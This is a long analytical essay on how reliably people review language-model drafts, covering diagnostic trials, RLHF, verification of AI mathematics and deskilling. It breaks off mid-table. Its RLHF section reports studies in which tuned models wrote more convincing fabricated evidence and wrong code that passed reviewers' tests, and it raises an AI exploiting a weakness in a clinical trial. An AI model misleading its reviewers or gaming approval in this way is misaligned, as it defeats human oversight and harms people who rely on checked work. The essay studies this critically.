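*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors against a language model's mistakes. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

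Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which advice the physician had received. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

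These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

The wrong advice had a large effect even though using it was optional and the physicians had 20 hours of training. But both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have with none.

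A second trial with the same kind of cases, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1. All of them received advice with deliberate errors, again in three of six cases. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. These ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

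This suggests that many physicians could do better when shown where to look. It also suggests they had not looked hard enough without the signal, although the ratings may have given them information they lacked. The signal might work less well outside a trial, because the researchers planted these errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors that language models tend to make themselves. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

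Doctors can also make too little use of a model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors in another experiment followed wrong advice, so neither result gives a general figure for how much a draft influences its reviewer.

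### Whether an explanation helps

Seeing how a model reached its answer might help a reviewer find the faulty step, but it might also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting a diagnosis. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, and every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received either a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account leading to one diagnosis.

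| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step explanations is clearly larger than chance would produce.

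The last column shows that radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The advantage of the radiologists who saw the steps may have come partly from GPT-4 being right more often when it produced them.

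Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step group still did best. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the ranked-list group 95.8%, and step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. This second check is fairer in one respect, but it leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer and could make the most difference.

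The ranked list produced the most surprising result, because doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Readers may have treated the top diagnosis as a recommendation and the justification beneath it as evidence. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list, and its diagnosis was wrong in four with the step-by-step format. These errors weren't all on the same cases, so some of the difference between the formats may come from how hard the cases were.

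In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered once alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning and analysis. When the model's answer was biased, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so only their direction is useful.

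An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check its steps against something else. For example, a doctor reviewing a draft letter can find the right page of the chart faster if the letter gives the source of each dose, but a paragraph explaining why 5 milligrams is a sensible dose gives the doctor another reason not to check the chart.

### What happened in clinics

Errors are far more common in studies that plant them than they usually are at work. When the AI is mostly right, a reviewer who follows it may gain more from its correct suggestions than they lose from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each X-ray. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. This is strong evidence for the combined system,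 but it doesn't show how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for signs of copying. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report before the consultation.

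If the specialists were copying the reports, their notes on patients who had used the chatbot should differ from their other notes. Tao and colleagues trained software to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences between the two sets in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

This is good evidence that the reports didn't change the notes wholesale. But if the chatbot usually suggests the diagnosis the specialist would have made anyway, the notes will usually look the same whether or not the specialist copied it. The reports and the notes agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases and disagreed in only a few percent, and in the rest the specialists had left the diagnosis blank. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong, and Tao and colleagues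 didn't measure how many of its errors the specialists caught.

Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The specialists also examined and questioned the patient afterwards, which gave them evidence from outside the report. Someone who approves a letter at a desk has no second source unless they open the chart.

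A randomised trial in cardiology, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), gives more direct evidence of errors being caught. General cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, such as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. The cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of its fabrications, and together they made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any fabrications they didn't notice.

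### How human approval shapes the errors that remain

A draft can also be hard to judge because of how developers trained the model that wrote it. They tune many models on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Errors lower the score only if people notice them.

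Suppose the hospital's model gets 100 letters in 1,000 wrong. Half of the errors are obvious, and doctors miss 10% of them. The other half are subtle, and doctors miss 70%. In total, doctors miss 40 of the 100 errors, or 40%. The developers then tune the model on approval from people with similar blind spots. This removes 40 of the 50 obvious errors but only 10 of the 50 subtle ones. Doctors now miss 29 of the remaining 50 errors, which is fewer than before, but the miss rate has risen to 58%.

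Tuning could even make the model and its checker less reliable as a pair if the model learned to present wrong answers more convincingly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tuned one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after tuning without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes per question to check the model's answer and its argument against the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

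Tuning hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows the miss rate on questions that the models got wrong both before and after tuning.

| Task and source of approval | Miss rate before tuning | Miss rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
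| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they had not become lazier. The wrong answers had changed. On the stories, the tuned models' wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. Wen and colleagues had not used human ratings to tune the model for programming. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each task, because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests.

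The result became a standard example of how training on approval can go wrong, but the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of the examples, the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming tasks were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

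Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the version with general user preferences, using a newer model, Llama 3.1. They had it reason step by step and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again, the model learned little, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so missing information wasn't the only factor.

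They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, so their results don't show what the miss rates would have been. Even so, the figures in the table are poor estimates of what ordinary tuning does. Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that people with little time can't check a long text either. That is true of some human review. A doctor who approves letters without opening the chart is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. Approval rewards correct answers when people check them against the source, but otherwise it can reward answers that only look correct.

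*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that tuning on feedback raised the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and statements that were true but misleading. These results describe changes in language, not measured miss rates. Still, unsupported claims give a reviewer more to check, and a misleading but true statement can pass a check against the chart.

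Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. A hospital could create the same incentive by using its doctors' decisions to tune the model that writes their letters. Any letter that a doctor approved despite a wrong dose would then count as an example of a good letter.

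## Whether a reviewer can supply understanding that the model lacks

Many people who know that language models make things up still trust them when a person is in charge. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The model can't tell right from wrong in the subject.
2. The reviewer can.
3. So whatever passes review is as reliable as the reviewer.

By this reasoning, a hospital could use a model that understands nothing about medicine, because the doctor who approves its letters understands enough to make up for this.

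The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. A doctor who could spot a wrong dose may still not open the chart. Under the odds formula, the reliability of accepted drafts also depends on the model, so with the same reviewer, a larger share of a weaker model's accepted drafts are wrong.

The conclusion is strictly true when the reviewer works out every answer alone and replaces the draft's answer whenever the two differ. The results are then exactly as reliable as the reviewer, but the model has contributed nothing to them.

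### The Clever Hans argument

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) accepts the first premise but draws a less comforting conclusion from it. An earlier version of the argument appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023.

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintentional movements that questioners made when the taps reached the right number. Hans couldn't give the answer when the questioner didn't know it.

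Kambhampati thinks the same thing happens when a person keeps prompting a model until it gets something right. The model guesses, and the person, who knows the answer, tells it to try again until the right answer appears. The person's knowledge determines which guess counts, though it may look as though the model worked out the problem with some encouragement. Kambhampati concludes that the person deserves the credit and blame for the accuracy of the result.

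A hypothetical example shows how much the person can contribute. Suppose three people use the same model, which has a 20% chance of being right on each independent attempt. The first always recognises the right answer and, allowing ten attempts, will get it 89% of the time. The second can't recognise it, so they have to pick an answer blindly and will be right 20% of the time, however many attempts they allow. The third recognises every right answer but also accepts one wrong answer in five. If they keep prompting until they accept an answer, it will be right 56% of the time.

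So the method fails when the person can't verify the answer, which is often when they most want help.

Kambhampati's evidence that models only guess came from planning problems such as Blocks World, where the task is to work out how to restack blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these. It solved far fewer when Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that ordinary planning programs handle easily. This suggests that GPT-4 was relying on familiar wording. Asking models to criticise their own plans made the results worse, because they rejected correct plans and accepted faulty ones. Kambhampati still thought models were valuable sources of ideas, as long as something else checked them.

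The comparison with Hans suggests testing the model without the person who knows the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The AI agents could search the web and run programs, but received no hints from people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

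Nobody was steering the agent towards these answers, so the Clever Hans explanation doesn't fit. People did choose the problems and state them precisely, which Chandra and colleagues consider a large part of a physicist's work. But for calculations like these, a model can now do more than guess. Kambhampati's argument still applies to everyday back-and-forth prompting, where it is often unclear how much of the answer came from the person.

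### What people have meant by "understanding"

Someone might reply that Astra calculates well but still understands nothing. Whether that matters for review depends on what "understanding" means.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends, and argued that a system trained only on text can't learn it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described researchers as split on whether these models understand language, and suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discussed why AI doesn't think or reason like people.

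Under Bender and Koller's definition, a model could solve every physics problem without understanding any of them, so the results of 2026 don't refute their view. But their view doesn't support the first premise either. That premise is about telling right answers from wrong ones, which a model may do well whether or not it grasps what a speaker intends.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan, is more useful to a reviewer. When a person explains a concept correctly, we usually assume they can apply it, because people who misunderstand a concept tend to explain it wrongly too. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. One model explained a rhyme scheme correctly but couldn't complete a poem in that scheme.

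If a model's mistakes don't follow human patterns, reviewers will look for them in the wrong places. Suppose two models have the same error rate, each getting 20 letters in 1,000 wrong. One makes its mistakes in complicated letters, where doctors expect trouble and miss 20% of errors, so four get through. The other makes them in routine letters, which doctors skim and where they miss 80% of errors, so 16 get through.

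Models continued to make unexpected mistakes in 2026. In July, a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that the premise was wrong and no counterexample existed, probably because its training data predated the discovery. Few people would expect this mistake from an AI system that had just helped find the counterexample.

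Chandra and colleagues' agents provide other examples. On one problem, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the question. Without web access, Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Weaker agents made more mistakes, some of which would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Opus's mistakes were subtler. A reviewer who has just watched a model complete a very hard calculation may not think to check whether it used the numbers in the question.

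### A reviewer who knows the answer

The second premise is most plausible when the reviewer already knows the answer, as a teacher does when marking an exercise. The reviewer can then quickly compare the draft with that answer and catch mistakes even in unexpected places. But reviewers can think they know the answer and be wrong.

Chandra and colleagues marked Astra's physics answers against solutions supplied by the experts who had contributed the problems. At first, Astra appeared to have made mistakes on several problems besides the one it really failed. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases.

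If the experts had reviewed Astra's work and replaced every answer that differed from their own, they would have corrected one wrong answer and spoiled several right ones. Rechecking both answers whenever they differed avoided this.

Rechecking only disagreements can't reveal an error that the expert and the model share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Most workplaces also have fewer resources for settling disagreements. For example, a doctor with 60 letters to approve can't consult a colleague every time the model's answer differs from their own.

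### A reviewer who can check but not produce

People can often check an answer they could never have found. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place.

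The counterexample is a map that turns three numbers into three others. The mathematician Terence Tao went through it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. If the inputs are *x*, *y* and *z*, the third output is:

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

This is 0 at the point (0, 0, −1/4). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. The other two outputs match as well, so the map sends both points to the same place. We still have to check that the map keeps neighbouring points apart, which requires that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero. A routine calculation shows that it equals −2 everywhere.

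Tao called the verification extremely quick but thought nobody was likely to find the map by brute force. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients all vanish, and each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement.

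The reviewer here doesn't need to understand why the map works. Mathematicians knew it was correct before they could explain it geometrically, and Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step. Kambhampati's division of credit doesn't fit this case well. The announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, but nobody knew the answer in advance, so nobody could have steered the model towards it by recognising it.

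Few checks are this quick and complete. A counterexample is a single object, and a short calculation covers everything that matters about it. A doctor who didn't write the letter can similarly check a dose against the chart. But no short calculation shows that the letter has left out nothing important, or that the drug was the right choice. Most drafts contain some claims that the reviewer can check quickly and others that require judgment.

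### A reviewer who can do neither

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Only some came with a certificate that a computer can check.

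Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards a proof of the conjecture. Few people are better qualified to review such a proof, yet she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked Astra to piece together claims scattered across it. A reviewer who relies on a model in this way can adopt its mistakes.

A certificate settles whether the Unique Games proof is correct, no matter who has read it. Without one, approval from someone who can't follow a proof is very little evidence that it's correct. If a reviewer is as likely to accept a wrong draft as a correct one, their acceptance doesn't change the odds that a draft is correct. The approval may even do harm if other people take it to mean that somebody has checked the work.

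In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Under the new rules, each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author speaking. Authors may use AI to prepare it, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC's *Call for Papers* says that all listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission.

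Someone who submits a paper written by a model is that paper's first reviewer, so the video tests the reviewer as well as the draft. The video may improve reliability, since an author who can explain the main idea is more likely to notice a gap in the argument. But it is weak evidence that the paper is correct, because an author can clearly explain a proof that contains a subtle mistake, or rehearse an explanation that a model supplied.

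The committee's stated aims also went beyond catching errors to limiting the number of submissions, keeping up their quality and avoiding talks by people who can't answer basic questions. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 contains 1,665.

Universities face the same problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly. Fortnow doubts that disclosures of AI use will be enough, because people will word them carefully or misleadingly once their careers depend on them.

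Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, gives another reason to want an author who understands the work. If a claim fails and its authors can't explain it, there is nobody to ask what went wrong. Hullman discusses Tao's thought experiment, in which an AI produces a cancer treatment. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course take it. Hullman worries that the AI might have exploited a weakness in the trial.

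The critics are right about a patient with no better option. But if we know only that the treatment passed the trial, we can't be more certain that it works than we are that the trial was sound. Understanding how the treatment works gives us a second way to find problems, one that may still help when the trial is flawed.

### When review lowers reliability

A reviewer who knows less than the model can make its work worse. Suppose the model's error rate is *q*, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong drafts, and the reviewer turns a share *s* of the correct drafts into wrong ones. Review raises joint reliability only if:

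*q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *s*

As the model improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct drafts to spoil. For a reviewer who corrects 80% of wrong drafts, the limits are:

| Model error rate | Share of correct drafts the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 34% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% |

The reviewer in the first section's example corrected 80% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 1% of the correct ones. With that model, review was clearly worthwhile. At the same rates, but with a model that is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time, review would make the results less reliable.

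Trials with doctors suggest that this can happen. The best known, which Sánchez reviewed, is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the doctors with or without its help. Graders gave points for the correct diagnosis, but also for listing plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, so the score is not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly. This scheme may favor a model that writes long, thorough answers.

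GPT-4's score also came from only three runs through six cases. The estimated gap of 16 points between GPT-4 and the doctors without it could plausibly be from 2 to 30. The researchers had refined the prompt for these runs, while the doctors wrote their own, so the doctors may never have seen answers as good as those that scored 92%. They may also have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

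Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and commented on the differences. The 70 doctors worked on cases in the same format. Doctors without AI scored 75%, those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the main results and 90% according to the abstract.

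The new design helped doctors a great deal. When doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases after they saw the AI's assessment and went down in 12. But the difference between the doctors with AI and the AI alone was small enough to be chance, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors made the AI's answers better or worse.

The transcripts also suggested that the AI was biased towards the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but doctors who answered first pasted in their answers with the case. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a model should therefore keep the doctor's answer out of the prompt.

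People did better in other trials. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model were more accurate than both the model alone and students without it. In an earlier experiment, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, then let them revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other, but every doctor worked on the same case.

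*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports similar gains for 42 orthopaedic doctors who diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The less senior doctors improved from 42% to 69%, and the senior ones from 59% to 83%. Doctors who see a case twice might improve slightly anyway, but probably not by this much. Neither this result nor the chest pain result shows whether the doctors did better than the model would have alone.

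The senior orthopaedic doctors kept most of their lead after seeing the suggestions, but in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the differences between experience levels were no longer significant once doctors had seen a model's output. With seven doctors at each level and five cases, the study could easily have missed real differences. If the differences did disappear, the final answers depended more on the model than on the doctor's knowledge, contrary to the assumption behind the argument for review.

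In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' trial, clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, so none of this means that a hospital should remove its doctors. A doctor who has met the patient may know something the model doesn't, and can then correct a model that is otherwise better at diagnosis.

### When people and models correct each other

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports who caught whose mistakes during real laboratory work. Over three sessions totalling more than 50 hours, one scientist directed a team of AI agents that used intense X-rays to map films of tiny particles. A lead agent divided up the work, and specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. Luthra and colleagues kept every message and used AI models to trace each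 correction back to whoever had made the mistake.

The agents caught several of the scientist's mistakes. The scientist named the wrong data folder, gave a value that was off by a factor of ten, and said no data had been collected when the files were already on disk. The scientist also gave an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector, and an agent discovered the error from calibration data. In these cases, the agents could tell what was correct and the scientist was mistaken, so both premises of the argument for review failed.

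The scientist was better at noticing results that made no physical sense. In one case, the measurements drifted towards the wrong kind of particle arrangement. In another, the software reported orientations for places where the data had no valid peak. In a third, although the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, the scientist saw on a plot that the measured points were still 0.05 millimetres apart. The setting was correct but had no effect, and a specialist agent found and fixed the fault in the program.

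The agents mostly checked code, logs and files, while the scientist looked at the outputs. Because they used different evidence, one could catch a mistake the other would have missed. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third, but made only one repair across all three. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or fixing the error, so it is hard to credit the person alone.

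The study covers one scientist at one instrument, and the models' tracing wasn't perfect. A human annotator confirmed between 62% and 86% of the traced chains sampled, depending on the type. The main patterns remained when Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that two models from another company also confirmed. But the records contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so we can't calculate a miss rate for the scientist or the agents from them.

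## What long use of AI does to a reviewer's skill

Reviewers learn much of what they need to check a task by doing it themselves. A doctor who has written thousands of letters has looked up many doses and knows which ones are easy to confuse. Once a model writes the letters, the doctor gets less practice and may slowly become worse at checking them. The reviewer's reliability would then depend on how long they had worked with a model, even if the model never changed.

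### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can't automate everything. The operators still have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes them worse at this:

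1. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one.
2. Knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute.
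3. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. They therefore need more skill than they did before automation, but they have less.
4. The first people to watch an automated plant used to run it by hand. They rely on skills that their successors will never have had the chance to learn.

An overseer who rarely has to step in needs more training. Operators who handle several alarms a day get plenty of practice in their ordinary work, but if the system fails only once a year, nearly all of their practice has to come from training. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

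Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 of the hospital's letters a year and catches 80% of the errors. The doctor corrects 80 letters if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but only eight if it is wrong 1% of the time. A better model therefore gives the doctor less practice at correcting errors and less incentive to look for them.

Some of Bainbridge's argument applies less well here. The operators she described sometimes had only seconds to act and needed precise hand movements, whereas a doctor checking a letter can stop and look something up.

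### Three effects that look alike

A doctor who misses more errors after a year with AI may have lost a skill. One who trained with AI from the start may never have acquired it, and one who still has it may be paying less attention that day, as in the experiments on complacency.

You can't tell from a single score which of these explanations applies, but each calls for a different remedy. An inattentive doctor should do well again as soon as they have a reason to concentrate. A doctor who has lost a skill needs practice, and one who never had it needs to learn it.

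### Colonoscopies without AI

The main evidence that experienced professionals get worse after using AI comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors had the AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

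They measured how often doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| | Before AI, without it | After AI arrived, without it | After AI arrived, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

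These doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, they averaged 27.6 years of experience, and they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. That would be a lapse of attention, although the paper's title calls it deskilling.

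Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

The last column of the table partly supports these explanations. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, but in this study detection with AI was still below the earlier rate without it, so something other than lost skill may have lowered detection at all the centres. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further research rather than a demonstrated effect.

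*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no such decline over three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital introduced AI got better at finding them without its help. The other doctors showed no significant change.

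An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. That seems too strong. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so we don't know whether doctors would have improved even more without it. The study also left out examinations by novices, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

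In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East raise another problem. Doctors in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group points out that there were only 47 such cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. But if the matching missed such differences, a gradual change in the patients could also have hidden a loss of skill.

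A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. All of this evidence is also indirect, because it shows how well doctors find growths on their own, which may change differently from how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

### Programmers who learned with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, at least over a short period. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Both groups could search the web, and the assistant, based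 on GPT-4o, could write complete solutions on request.

Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the total, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, but all 26 people who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

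The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught people how the library works. If so, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some of the experience people need to recognise them.

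The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it for all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
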